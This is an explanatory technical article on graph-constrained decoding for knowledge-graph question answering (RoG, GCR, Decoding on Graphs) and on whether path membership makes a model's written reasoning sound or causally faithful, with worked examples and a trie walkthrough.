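# Constraining a language model's reasoning to knowledge-graph paths, and whether this makes the reasoning faithful

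## Knowledge graphs, reasoning chains and how a language model generates text

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which entities (people, places, institutions) are nodes and the relations between them are labelled links. A program can answer a question by following links from an entity named in the question to the entity it asks for. *Reasoning on Graphs* by Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) gives the example "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" One link runs from Northern District to Israel, the country it is a division of, and another runs from Israel to parliamentary system, its form of government. The path to the answer therefore has two links, or hops. ChatGPT, which was told to reason step by step but had no graph to consult, responded to the same question by asking for more detail.

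Language models can also write chains like this one themselves. Ordinary text generation doesn't tie each written step to a fact, so a model can write a plausible chain that contains a false step and still reach the right answer. The same group published an example two years later in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model to write a path through a knowledge graph and then an answer, and ran it with and without a rule that confines the path to facts in the graph. One question was where JaMarcus Russell, an American football player, is from. Without the rule, the model wrote a path with Tampa as Russell's place of birth, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. With the rule, both the path and the answer had Mobile.

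Both runs get full marks if only the answers are scored. In a companion case, about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the unconstrained model made up a child for Ferguson, gave the child the wrong mother, and named her as the wife. That false chain led to a false answer, which ordinary scoring would catch. The Russell case is more troublesome because anyone who read the chain as an explanation of the answer would form false beliefs about both Russell and how the model arrived at the answer "Mobile".

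### Triples, paths and Freebase

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile). Formally a graph *G* is a set of triples (*e*, *r*, *e′*), with *e* and *e′* drawn from a set of entities and *r* from a set of relations. A path is a sequence of triples in which each starts at the entity where the last one ended:

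*e*₀ –*r*₁→ *e*₁ –*r*₂→ … –*r*ₗ→ *e*ₗ, where every (*e*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ) is in *G*.

The length *l* of a path is the number of hops in it. In knowledge graph question answering, a system receives a question and a graph and must return the entities that answer the question. Researchers usually simplify the task by assuming that the names in the question have already been matched to nodes in the graph, so the system can start from those nodes.

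Much of this research uses Freebase, a graph that the American company Metaweb opened to the public in 2007 and filled from Wikipedia, other databases and users' contributions. Google later bought Metaweb and closed Freebase on 2 May 2016. Douglas (2016) promised in the closing notice, *So long and thanks for all the data!*, to leave the data available indefinitely. Google's *Data Dumps* page offers the last copy, 250 gigabytes of triples when unpacked, with a warning that it is outdated and unmaintained. A reasoning step can therefore match Freebase exactly and still be years out of date. Most experiments use only a slice of Freebase. Luo and colleagues used the same slice in both of their papers, with 2,566,291 entities, 7,058 relations and 8,309,195 triples.

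Hops in Freebase don't always correspond to steps a person would recognise. A triple links only two entities, but many facts involve more, such as an award nomination, which has an award, a film and one or more nominees. Freebase represents these facts by linking each of the parties to an unnamed mediator node. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) gives the example of the BAFTA award for best film and *A Room with a View*. A reader would call the nomination one fact, but getting from the award to the film in the graph takes two hops, through a node with a meaningless identifier.

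### The two question sets

Two sets of test questions recur throughout this work. One is WebQuestionsSP, or WebQSP, which Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) built from an older collection of 5,810 questions and described in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. Five annotators who knew Freebase well tried to write a database query that returns the answers to each question. They succeeded with 4,737. The other 1,073 were ambiguous ("where did romans go?"), were unsuited to Freebase, or could not be turned into queries for some other reason.

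In one of their worked examples, the query for "who voiced meg on family guy?" starts at the character Meg Griffin, passes through a mediator node for a television appearance, and arrives at an actor. It also requires that the series be *Family Guy* and that the performance be a voice part. A path can represent the route from Meg Griffin to the actor but not these two conditions. So a path can consist entirely of real, properly joined triples and still ignore part of what the question asked.

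Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built the harder set, Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), from WebQSP queries. Their program added a step or a condition to each query and generated a stilted English version, which crowd workers then rephrased. CWQ has 34,689 questions. About 45% are compositions, in which the answer to one lookup is used in the next ("Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?"). Another 45% are conjunctions ("What films star Taylor Lautner and have costume designs by Nina Proctor?"). The rest are superlatives and comparatives. Talmor and Berant acknowledge that this procedure produces an artificial mix of questions. Later audits found errors in both sets.

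The figures in the table come from the 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues and cover the portions of each set that they used.

| | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 2,826 | 27,639 |
| Test questions | 1,628 | 3,531 |
| One hop | 65.5% | 40.9% |
| Two hops | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Three hops or more | none | 20.8% |
| Exactly one correct answer | 51.2% | 70.6% |
| Ten or more correct answers | 12.1% | 4% |

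Two fifths of the "complex" questions need only one hop, probably because of the conjunctions. The answer to a conjunction can be one hop from one of the entities in the question, and the difficulty lies in the second condition, which a hop count doesn't measure.

Because many questions have several correct answers, researchers report two scores, both of which assess only the answers and not the path. Hit is the share of questions for which a correct answer appears in the output. F1 balances precision (how many of the given answers are correct) against recall (how many of the correct answers the system gave). If a question has ten correct answers and a system returns only one of them, it gets a full Hit but an F1 of about 0.18, because its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1.

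### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) lays out the process, the model turns the text so far into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores *z* into probabilities:

*P*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

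The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Names of entities and relations often take several tokens (a tokenizer might split "born_in" into "born" and "_in"), so writing a single hop of a path means picking several tokens in turn.

The simplest way to choose the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.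 Constrained decoding also removes tokens before the choice, but it removes those that break a stated rule, however probable they are.

Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step. Suppose a model gives the first token A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the best continuation of A has probability 0.5 while the best continuation of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an output with probability 0.30. A beam of two follows both and finds the better output, which starts with B and has probability 0.36. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search because it does badly on open-ended text and produces outputs that are too similar. It remains useful for graph paths, where it provides several high-scoring candidates to compare. The 2025 system of Luo and colleagues keeps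 ten candidates.

These procedures use probabilities that the model learned from text, and none of them checks facts. "Tampa" is a likely kind of word to follow "place of birth", whether or not it is correct.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Earlier researchers had trained models to produce such steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a large enough model will write them without further training if the prompt contains a few worked examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%. Some later models, such as OpenAI's o1, learned to write long chains through reinforcement learning.

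Luo and colleagues write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a sum over the possible chains *z*:

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ_z *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*) · *P*(*z* | *q*).

The factor *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*) is the probability of the answer given both the question and the chain. In writing the answer, the model can also use its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can recall from its weights without being shown any facts. The formula therefore allows the answer to depend heavily on the chain, slightly, or not at all. In the Russell example, the written chain contained Tampa but not Mobile, so Mobile must have come from the question and the weights.

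### Three ways to join a model to a graph

The most common approach is to retrieve facts from the graph and put them in the prompt. RoG, a 2023 system by Luo and colleagues, does this with whole paths. A language model first proposes plans, which are sequences of relations without entities. For the opening question, one plan is "is a division of", then "has form of government". A search program follows each plan through the graph from the entity in the question and collects every path that fits. The model then reads these paths and writes an answer with an explanation. To train the model to plan, the researchers took the shortest paths between question and answer in the training data and treated them all as valid plans, regardless of what the relations meant.

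The retrieved paths clearly affect the answers. On WebQSP, the full system reached an F1 of 70.8, against 49.7 without any retrieved paths and 35.2 with random ones. The researchers conclude that random paths are worse than none, but their results support this only on WebQSP. On CWQ, the full system scored 56.2, against 33.8 without any paths and 37.6 with random ones.

Retrieval controls what the model reads but doesn't restrict what it writes. When RoG was asked for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, it retrieved two paths through the St. Louis Cardinals, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. It chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer, but the method would not have stopped it from choosing Roger Dean Stadium or writing a step found in neither path. The 2025 paper cites another group's error analysis that put RoG's hallucination errors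 at 33%.

A second approach treats the model as an agent that queries the graph step by step. In Think-on-Graph, one of the systems that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, the model looks at the links around its current position, picks some to follow, and decides at each stage whether to continue or to answer. If it reaches its depth limit first, it can answer from knowledge stored in its parameters. The repeated querying is slow. In measurements by Luo and colleagues on WebQSP, Think-on-Graph averaged 11.6 model calls and 16 seconds per question, compared with two calls and 2.6 seconds for RoG.

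The third approach, constrained generation, limits which tokens the model can write. Luo and colleagues call their 2025 version graph-constrained reasoning, or GCR. While the model writes a path, the program blocks every token that would lead off the graph, so the model cannot give Tampa as a birthplace unless the graph contains that fact. Once the path is complete, the program lifts the block and the model writes a hypothesis answer. In the same comparison, GCR took two model calls and 3.6 seconds.

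This arrangement raises two questions. The first is what the constraint ensures about the path and the answer that follows it. The second is whether the steps in the path produced that answer or the model would have given it anyway. In the constrained run on JaMarcus Russell, the path ends in Mobile and the model answers Mobile. The same model had also answered Mobile after writing Tampa, so its answer in the constrained run may not have come from the path.

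## What faithful and sound mean for a chain of graph facts

Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if every step in it is a fact in the knowledge graph. The path in the constrained run on JaMarcus Russell qualifies because all its steps are in Freebase. Researchers who study how to explain a model's behaviour would call that path faithful only if it reflected how the model arrived at "Mobile". Some researchers also call graph chains "sound", which in logic describes an argument whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them.

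### Faithful to the graph

Luo and colleagues call their standard "KG-constrained zero hallucination", where KG stands for knowledge graph. A model meets it when the graph contains the reasoning paths that the model writes, meaning that the steps are triples in the graph and they connect. In their experiments, they count a path as faithful if it occurs in the graph, and they include only questions that the model answered correctly. Outdated or irrelevant facts don't count as hallucinations if they are in the graph.

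Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, use a looser shape, which they call a well-formed chain. It is a sequence of triples *t*₁, *t*₂, … that meets two conditions. Every triple is in the graph, and every triple has at least one end that the question names or that an earlier triple contains. In symbols, if *tᵢ* = (*e*, *r*, *e′*), *Q* is the set of entities in the question and *V*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of entities in the triples before *tᵢ*, then

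*tᵢ* ∈ *G* and {*e*, *e′*} ∩ (*Q* ∪ *V*ᵢ₋₁) ≠ ∅.

Unlike a path, a well-formed chain can branch, and it can follow a link in either direction. This helps with questions that set more than one condition. For the question about films with Taylor Lautner in the cast and costumes by Nina Proctor, a chain can go from Lautner to a film and then add a second triple that links the same film to Proctor.

Li and colleagues argue that well-formed chains make reasoning "faithful and sound". The first condition keeps out invented facts, and the second keeps the model close to entities it has already visited. But the definition takes only the named entities from the question, so "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?" and "Where was Niall Ferguson born?" have the same well-formed chains. A triple giving Glasgow as his birthplace is well formed for both questions. Li and colleagues describe a well-formed chain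 as one that leads to an answer, but neither condition requires this.

They warn that an "irrelevant (though valid)" triple can mislead later steps, and they keep several candidate chains to reduce this risk. In their worked example, a chain that starts at the film *Blue Hawaii* can continue to a filming location or to an actor. The graph contains both continuations, and the method relies on the model to prefer the one that suits the question.

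Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, add the condition that a faithful chain must lead to the correct answer. It must also have no factual errors, and each step must take up the conclusion of the one before. In practice, they test whether the graph contains a path from the question to the answer. Because the models they study write freely, the researchers first have to match each written step to a triple. They score each step's similarity to the triples in Freebase and treat the step as a factual error if the score falls below 0.7. Then they check that the matched triples join up and that the answer is right.

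This test rules out the Glasgow triple as a reason for naming Ferguson's wife, but it doesn't check what the relations between the two ends mean. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) notes that connecting two entities "does not establish that the resulting path answers the question". In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues study a similar problem by asking models to tell valid paths from corrupted ones. Some of the corrupted paths are "misguided", meaning that they are factual and coherent but come from other questions. Those paths are easy to reject because they start in the wrong place. A path that starts at the right entity and reaches the right answer through the wrong relations is harder to catch, and it passes the test.

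### True steps that don't support the answer

Luo and colleagues present such a path as a success for the constraint. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the constrained model writes a path from Ferguson to one of his children, and from the child to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. It then names her as the wife. The answer is correct and both steps are in the graph. But shared parenthood does not entail marriage, because two people can have a child without marrying, or can marry and later divorce.

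Following "children" and then "parents" from Ferguson leads to the parents of Ferguson's children, including Ferguson. If the graph lists both parents, a path from Ferguson to the child and back to Ferguson also passes the membership check. Something besides the relations therefore led the model to the right person.

A shared child is fair evidence of a marriage, and people often reason this way, but a reader still has to judge how strong that evidence is. Knowing that both triples are in Freebase doesn't help with that. The model had made the same inference in the unconstrained run, from a child it had invented, so the constraint corrected the facts but didn't change the inference.

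The example that Luo and colleagues use to introduce reasoning paths has a similar weakness. Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is the father of Charlie, so Alice "could be reasoned to be" Charlie's mother. This is a reasonable guess, and "could" implies no more than that, but she could also be his stepmother. Suppose a model is asked who Alice's child is and answers "Charlie", giving this path as its reason. The path is in the graph whether Charlie is Alice's child or only Bob's. If he is Alice's child, the path also passes the test of Nguyen and colleagues, even though it doesn't establish that he is.

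In a family example from Nguyen and colleagues, Justin Bieber is the child of Jeremy Bieber, who is the father of Jaxon Bieber, so Jaxon is Justin's brother. The two share a father, and the conclusion follows if we add only that Jaxon is male and is not Justin. Without the fact about sex, the same relations could lead to a sister. A well-formed chain could include a triple for Jaxon's sex because it would attach to an entity already in the chain, but a single path from Justin to Jaxon can't include it.

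These cases suggest a stricter test of support, which ignores the names of the entities and treats the relations as a query. For a sequence of relations *z* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₗ), let *R_z*(*e*) be the set of entities that a program reaches by following *z* from *e*. The path strictly supports its answer if every entity in *R_z*(*e*) must be a correct answer, whatever facts the graph contains. The path from Northern District to parliamentary system passes, because "is a division of" followed by "has form of government" restates the question. The Ferguson, Alice and Bieber paths fail. Soundness requires this kind of support as well as true steps, though many people would accept strong evidence instead of strict entailment.

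No program can apply the strict test without interpreting the question, so researchers compare a model's path with a reference path instead. Nguyen and colleagues take their reference paths from the database queries that come with the test questions, and count how many edits would turn the model's path into the reference. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions don't reveal which relations to follow, uses an F1 score between the two sequences of relations. For methods that show the model a whole neighbourhood of the graph at once, this score was 7 to 9 points higher on the questions they answered correctly than on all questions. For the baselines, it was 3 to 6 points higher. Correct answers were therefore more closely associated with correct paths in the first group, as one would expect if those methods found answers by finding the paths. Matching a reference path only approximates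 soundness, because a different path can sometimes support the answer equally well.

### Faithful to the model

The other meaning of "faithful" comes from interpretability research, the study of why models produce their outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on a false account of how the model reached its prediction.

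They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for each output. It highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct output, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the system worked. An explanation's usefulness to the reader is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful in this sense. This matters for graph paths because a short series of real facts that ends at the right answer is a very convincing explanation.

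Jacovi and Goldberg object to any test of faithfulness that depends on correct answers, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. The measure that Luo and colleagues use covers only correctly answered questions, and the test of Nguyen and colleagues requires a correct answer. These restrictions make sense for checking whether a correct answer is well supported, but would make little sense for finding out how the model works. In the unconstrained Ferguson run, the model may well have taken the wrong name directly from the path it invented. If so, that path is a faithful record of where the answer came from, even though it is false.

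They are also wary of models described as interpretable by design, and think this description needs testing like any other claim. They cite attention, the weights that a model gives to different parts of its input. Some researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until others questioned whether they reflected the model's decisions. Readers may likewise assume that a graph path explains an answer because the system makes its model write the path first.

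A path has a better claim to being faithful than highlighted words do, because the model has it available when it writes the answer. To test whether the path influences the answer, we can change the path and see if the answer changes. Li and colleagues noticed that their models fell back on internal knowledge when the graph held no plausible answer. They left out questions whose graph lacked the correct answer because they wanted to study reasoning on graphs.

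Nguyen and colleagues show how easily the two senses can be confused. They found that the gap between correct answers and faithful chains widened as models got larger, and they suggest that larger models may know the answer without needing to reason. That may be right, but their test compares written chains with Freebase and doesn't measure what produced the answers. A model could depend entirely on a chain that contains a false step, or write a perfect chain and not use it to reach its answer.

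The constraint adds a difficulty that Jacovi and Goldberg did not have to consider. When a program blocks a token, the path no longer shows what the model would have written by itself. Without the constraint, the model gave Tampa as Russell's birthplace, an error that the constrained path does not show. The unconstrained path is therefore more informative about what the model believed. The constrained path could still be faithful to how the model and constraint together reached the answer, provided that the answer depended on that path. In the rest of this discussion, causal faithfulness means that the written steps reflect the computation, including the constraint, that produced the answer.

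Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation "will likely never be found", because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input. This approach suits graph paths because a path might matter a great deal to the model's answer about an obscure person, whom it can hardly recall, and very little to its answer about a celebrity.

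### How the three properties come apart

Path membership, soundness and causal faithfulness can each hold without the others. The table gives a case of each, and a fourth case in which the first two hold but causal faithfulness does not. The last column relies on what the description assumes about how the answer was produced, because nobody can tell this from the text alone.

| Case | Path membership | Soundness | Causal faithfulness |
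|---|---|---|---|
| The constrained path through Ferguson's child, if the model would have named Hirsi Ali anyway | yes | no | no |
| A chain stating that Prince Harry's wife is Meghan Markle, if the model would have named her anyway | no | yes | no |
| The unconstrained path through an invented child of Ferguson, if the model took the wife's name from it | no | no | yes |
| The constrained path from Russell to Mobile, if the model would have answered "Mobile" anyway | yes | yes | no |

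The second row depends on the age of the graph. Prince Harry married in 2018, two years after Freebase closed, so a true and relevant statement about his wife fails the membership check. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) makes this point more generally: a path can be missing because the graph is incomplete, even though the fact is true. A strict rule that checks only such a graph cannot keep every true chain that the graph lacks and also reject every false one, because the graph provides no way to distinguish them.

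### The case for checking membership first

Membership is still useful because a program can check it by looking up each triple, without a human judge or a second model, and will get the same result every time. Checking soundness requires someone to interpret the question, and checking causal faithfulness requires experiments on the model. An auditor with a thousand chains to review would sensibly start with the lookup, because a chain that fails it needs outside evidence before anyone can rely on it. Membership also makes the later checks easier. Anyone who reads the Ferguson path can see that it wrongly goes through a child, which they couldn't see if the model had given only the name.

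*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) takes roughly this position about a different task, turning sentences into triples. It treats being grounded in the graph as necessary but not sufficient for a triple to be correct. It reports that 45% of the triples GPT-4 produced on one dataset, and 37% on another, were not grounded. But its definition of "grounded" is weaker than path membership, since the two entities and the relation must each be present in the graph, but the graph doesn't have to connect them. By that definition, a triple giving Tampa as Russell's birthplace could count as grounded, as long as Russell, Tampa and the birthplace relation all appear somewhere in the graph.

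In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish path membership from two further checks that some systems offer. Type compatibility requires entities and relations to be of suitable kinds. Statistical coverage concerns how often a set of candidate paths will include a suitable one, assuming new questions resemble those used to calibrate the system. They treat alignment with the intended question as a separate requirement that passing these checks does not establish. The Ferguson path shows why type compatibility is not enough. A wife has to be a person, so a child's other parent passes the type check whether or not the parents are married.

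*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) divides the problem into three checks: whether the evidence covers the question, whether the reasoning addresses the question, and whether the evidence supports the reasoning. The paper studies systems that search for evidence and then reason about it, not constrained decoders, but the same distinctions apply. Its method, GraphRail, turns the question's requirements, the evidence and the reasoning into structured claims and compares them, without consulting a correct answer or using a language model as a judge. Across three sets of multi-hop questions and three reasoning systems, it caught a larger share of errors than verifiers that rely on a generative model.

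The Ferguson path passes the third check because both steps are in the graph. It fails the second because the question is about a marriage and the path never mentions one. The result of the first check depends on what evidence the system has. If that evidence includes a record of the marriage, the model could have taken a better path but didn't. If not, no path within the evidence could have answered the question. All three checks compare texts and facts with one another, so a chain could pass them even if the model ignored it when answering.

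A system can avoid that last problem by computing the answer with a database query over the graph instead of having the model produce it. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) does this and records which statements the query used and how it combined them. The record is a polynomial, in which *ab* + *c* means that the query can derive the answer from statements *a* and *b* together, or from *c* alone. Each statement links back to its source text, so a user can check both the statement and the query. In 400 cases from two sets of multi-hop questions, this exposed errors in the extracted statements and in the queries, even for some answers that were correct. The query can still misrepresent the question, but the record identifies which statements produced the answer.

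## How graph constraints control each generated token

Constrained decoding on graph paths developed from a method for writing the titles of Wikipedia articles. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced GENRE, a system that reads a passage and names the article it refers to. Earlier systems stored a long list of numbers for each article and picked the article whose numbers best matched the passage, which took about 24 gigabytes for 6 million articles. GENRE needs far less memory because it writes the title one token at a time. But a model that writes freely can invent a title, so the program has to restrict it to titles that exist.

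GENRE does this with a trie, a tree that stores strings by their shared beginnings. Each node holds a token, and each route from the root to a leaf spells one title. "New York City" and "New York Times" share the nodes for "New" and "York" and then split. At every step, the program finds the node for the text generated so far, and the model can generate only the tokens in that node's children. The trie for all 6 million titles has about 17 million internal nodes and takes up about 600 megabytes. GENRE searches it with a small beam, typically keeping ten partial titles at each step. The running time depends on the beam size and title length, not on the number of articles. Titles average six tokens.

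A program can remove forbidden tokens before or after softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities. Removing them before softmax makes the permitted tokens' probabilities add up to one, while removing them afterwards leaves those probabilities unchanged, so they add up to less than one. De Cao and colleagues tried both and got better results by removing the tokens afterwards.

Another version copies out a document and adds links to Wikipedia. In ordinary text, the model can only copy the next word or open a bracket to mark the start of a name. Inside a name, it can only copy the next word or close the bracket. After closing the bracket, it must write a title from the trie. There are too many possible annotated documents to list in advance, so the program works out the permitted tokens at each step. Some later graph systems switch between free and constrained text in a similar way.

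### From names to paths

*GenIE* (2021) extended the method from names to triples, which its model extracts from text. A single trie of all possible triples would have been too large, so GenIE has one trie for entities and another for relations, and switches between them as it writes each triple. Every name is therefore valid, but the triple may not be in the graph. For example, if Tampa is a listed entity, the model can write that JaMarcus Russell was born there even if the graph doesn't contain that triple. This suits a system meant to find new facts, but it would not guarantee path membership.

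To keep the output on a path in the graph, the program must also check which links leave the current entity. *SQALER* (2021) used a similar constraint for question answering. Its decoder predicts a sequence of relations, and at each step it can select only relations that continue a path through the graph. However, it selects whole relations rather than individual tokens, and it doesn't output the entities between them.

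*Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2024) describes PEARLM, a film and music recommender that was one of the first systems to constrain complete paths. It gives a path as the reason for each recommendation. A three-hop path might go from a user to a film they watched, then to an actor in it, then to another film with the same actor. An earlier recommender of this kind often made up links, and in a survey of 164 people, only 23.3% detected the errors in such explanations.

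PEARLM's vocabulary consists of the graph's entities and relations, which the model learns to use from random walks through the graph. Each is a single token, so masking is simple. The program checks which tokens the graph allows after the current one and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so they can't appear. For each user, PEARLM generates 100 paths with 30 beams, using a penalty to push groups of beams towards different routes, and then ranks the paths by the average probability of their tokens. The last entity in the path is the recommendation, so the constraint applies to the answer as well as to the reasons for it.

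### Graph-constrained reasoning

GCR, the 2025 system of Luo and colleagues, uses an ordinary language model and vocabulary. It starts by collecting every path of up to *L* hops from the entities in the question. To do this it uses breadth-first search, which follows all the links from an entity, then all the links from the entities it has just reached, and so on. In the main experiments, *L* is 2. The program writes each path as a line of text with arrows between the names and a marker at each end. The model's tokenizer splits the lines into tokens, and the program stores them in a trie, which the researchers call a KG-Trie. In symbols,

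*W* = BFS(*G*, *E_q*, *L*), *T* = Tokenizer(*W*), *C* = Trie(*T*),

where *E_q* is the set of entities in the question, *W* is the set of paths and *T* contains their tokens.

The trie then works as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each possible next token:

*C*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁) = 1 if some path in *W* begins with *w*₁…*w*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The program multiplies the model's probability for each token by this value. The probability of a path *w* and an answer *a* becomes

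*P*(*a*, *w* | *q*) = *P*(*a* | *q*, *w*) · ∏ᵢ *P*(*w*ᵢ | *q*, *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁) · *C*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁).

If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, so the model can't write a path that leaves the trie. The only part of the question that *C* uses is its entities, so choosing a relevant path depends on the model's own probabilities.

The factor *P*(*a* | *q*, *w*) does not include *C* because the constraint applies only between the markers at the start and end of the path. After the end marker, the model writes its hypothesis answer as ordinary text, so the answer may not be the last entity in the path. Beam search covers the path and the answer together and returns the ten pairs with the highest joint probability.

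A second model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and all ten pairs and writes the final answers without any constraint. It can therefore be a commercial model that doesn't let users change its token scores. The first model has to run somewhere the program can change the first model's scores.

### Training on shortest paths

GCR's first model sees only the question and the names of its entities, not the graph, so it needs training to learn which relations Freebase uses and which of them tend to lead to answers. As with RoG, Luo and colleagues trained it on the shortest paths between question and answer. Many questions have several such paths, so WebQSP produced 28,307 training examples and CWQ produced 181,602. The model learns to write the path and then the answer, and the constraint is not applied during training.

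Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 14.5 hours on two GPUs. With the trained model, the system found a correct answer to 93% of WebQSP questions, compared with 28% with an untrained Llama model of the same size under the same constraint. The mask keeps a model on paths in the graph but does little to help it find the right one.

Training on shortest paths affects faithfulness because those paths don't have to express what the question asks. Freebase records a marriage through a mediator node, so it takes two hops to get from a husband to his wife. Going through a child to the child's mother also takes two hops. If the wife is also the child's mother, both paths count as equally good training examples, which may help explain why GCR found Niall Ferguson's wife through one of his children.

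Because every training path ends at a correct answer, training also rewards two ways of answering equally. The model can follow the path and repeat its last entity, or it can recall the answer from its weights and write a path that leads there.

### An example with five triples

Suppose the question is "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?" and the graph contains only these triples:

- (Russell, born_in, Mobile)
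- (Mobile, located_in, Alabama)
- (Russell, played_for, Raiders)
- (Raiders, founded_in, Oakland)
- (Buccaneers, based_in, Tampa)

With a limit of two hops, the search from Russell finds four paths, which end at Mobile, Alabama, the Raiders and Oakland. It never reaches the Buccaneers, so Tampa is missing from the trie even though it is in the graph. The trie looks like this, without the arrows and the opening marker:

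```
Russell
├── born ── _in ── Mob ── ile
│                         ├── (end)
│                         └── located ── _in ── Alabama ── (end)
└── played ── _for ── Raiders
                      ├── (end)
                      └── founded ── _in ── Oakland ── (end)
```

The tokenizer has split "Mobile" into "Mob" and "ile", and each relation into two pieces. The table uses invented probabilities to show the model writing a path, always choosing the most probable permitted token. The last column gives the permitted tokens' probabilities after the program has rescaled them to add up to one.

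| Text so far | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | born 0.50, from 0.30, played 0.10, others 0.10 | born 0.83, played 0.17 |
| Russell born | _in 0.80, _on 0.15, others 0.05 | _in 1.00 |
| Russell born_in | Tampa 0.60, Mob 0.15, New 0.15, others 0.10 | Mob 1.00 |
| Russell born_in Mob | ile 0.97, others 0.03 | ile 1.00 |
| Russell born_in Mobile | (end) 0.60, located 0.20, comma 0.15, others 0.05 | (end) 0.75, located 0.25 |

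The mask rules out Tampa, which the model would otherwise have written, and leaves "Mob" as the only allowed token, raising its probability from 0.15 to 1. The probability would also have risen to 1 from 0.001, so the finished path doesn't show how likely the model had considered Mobile. The model has a choice only at the start, between Russell's birthplace and his team, and at the end, where it can stop or continue to Alabama.

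Rescaling makes no difference to greedy decoding, because the most probable permitted token is the same either way. It can change the result of a beam search, which compares whole paths. Suppose that after "played" the model gives "_for" a probability of 0.90 and then "Raiders" 0.70, and that after "Raiders" it gives 0.80 to the end marker and 0.05 to "founded". Without rescaling, as in GENRE and in the GCR formula, the two shorter paths score

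Raiders: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.050
Mobile: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.035.

With rescaling, the path to the Raiders scores 0.16 and the path to Mobile 0.63. The high probability the model assigns to Tampa lowers Mobile's unscaled score, and rescaling removes this effect. So two programs that forbid the same tokens can rank the allowed paths differently.

### Decoding on Graphs

GCR builds its trie before the model starts writing. Decoding on Graphs, or DoG, the system of Li and colleagues, builds a new one for each triple. Its prompt contains three worked examples, the question and a list of triples that serves as the graph. The program starts with all the triples that include an entity from the question. These make up the query-centred subgraph, and the model's first triple has to come from it. Once the model has written a triple (*e*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *e′*ᵢ), the program adds every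 triple that shares an entity with it:

*G_q* ← *G_q* ∪ {(*e*, *r*, *e′*) ∈ *G* : {*e*, *e′*} ∩ {*e*ᵢ, *e′*ᵢ} ≠ ∅}.

The next triple has to come from this larger subgraph, which keeps the chain well formed.

In the five-triple graph, the subgraph starts with the triples for Russell's birthplace and his team. If the model writes the birthplace triple, the program adds the triple that places Mobile in Alabama. The model can then write that triple or the one for the Raiders. It can also repeat the triple it has just written, because the program never removes anything from the subgraph. By contrast, a GCR path that has reached Mobile can only stop or continue to Alabama.

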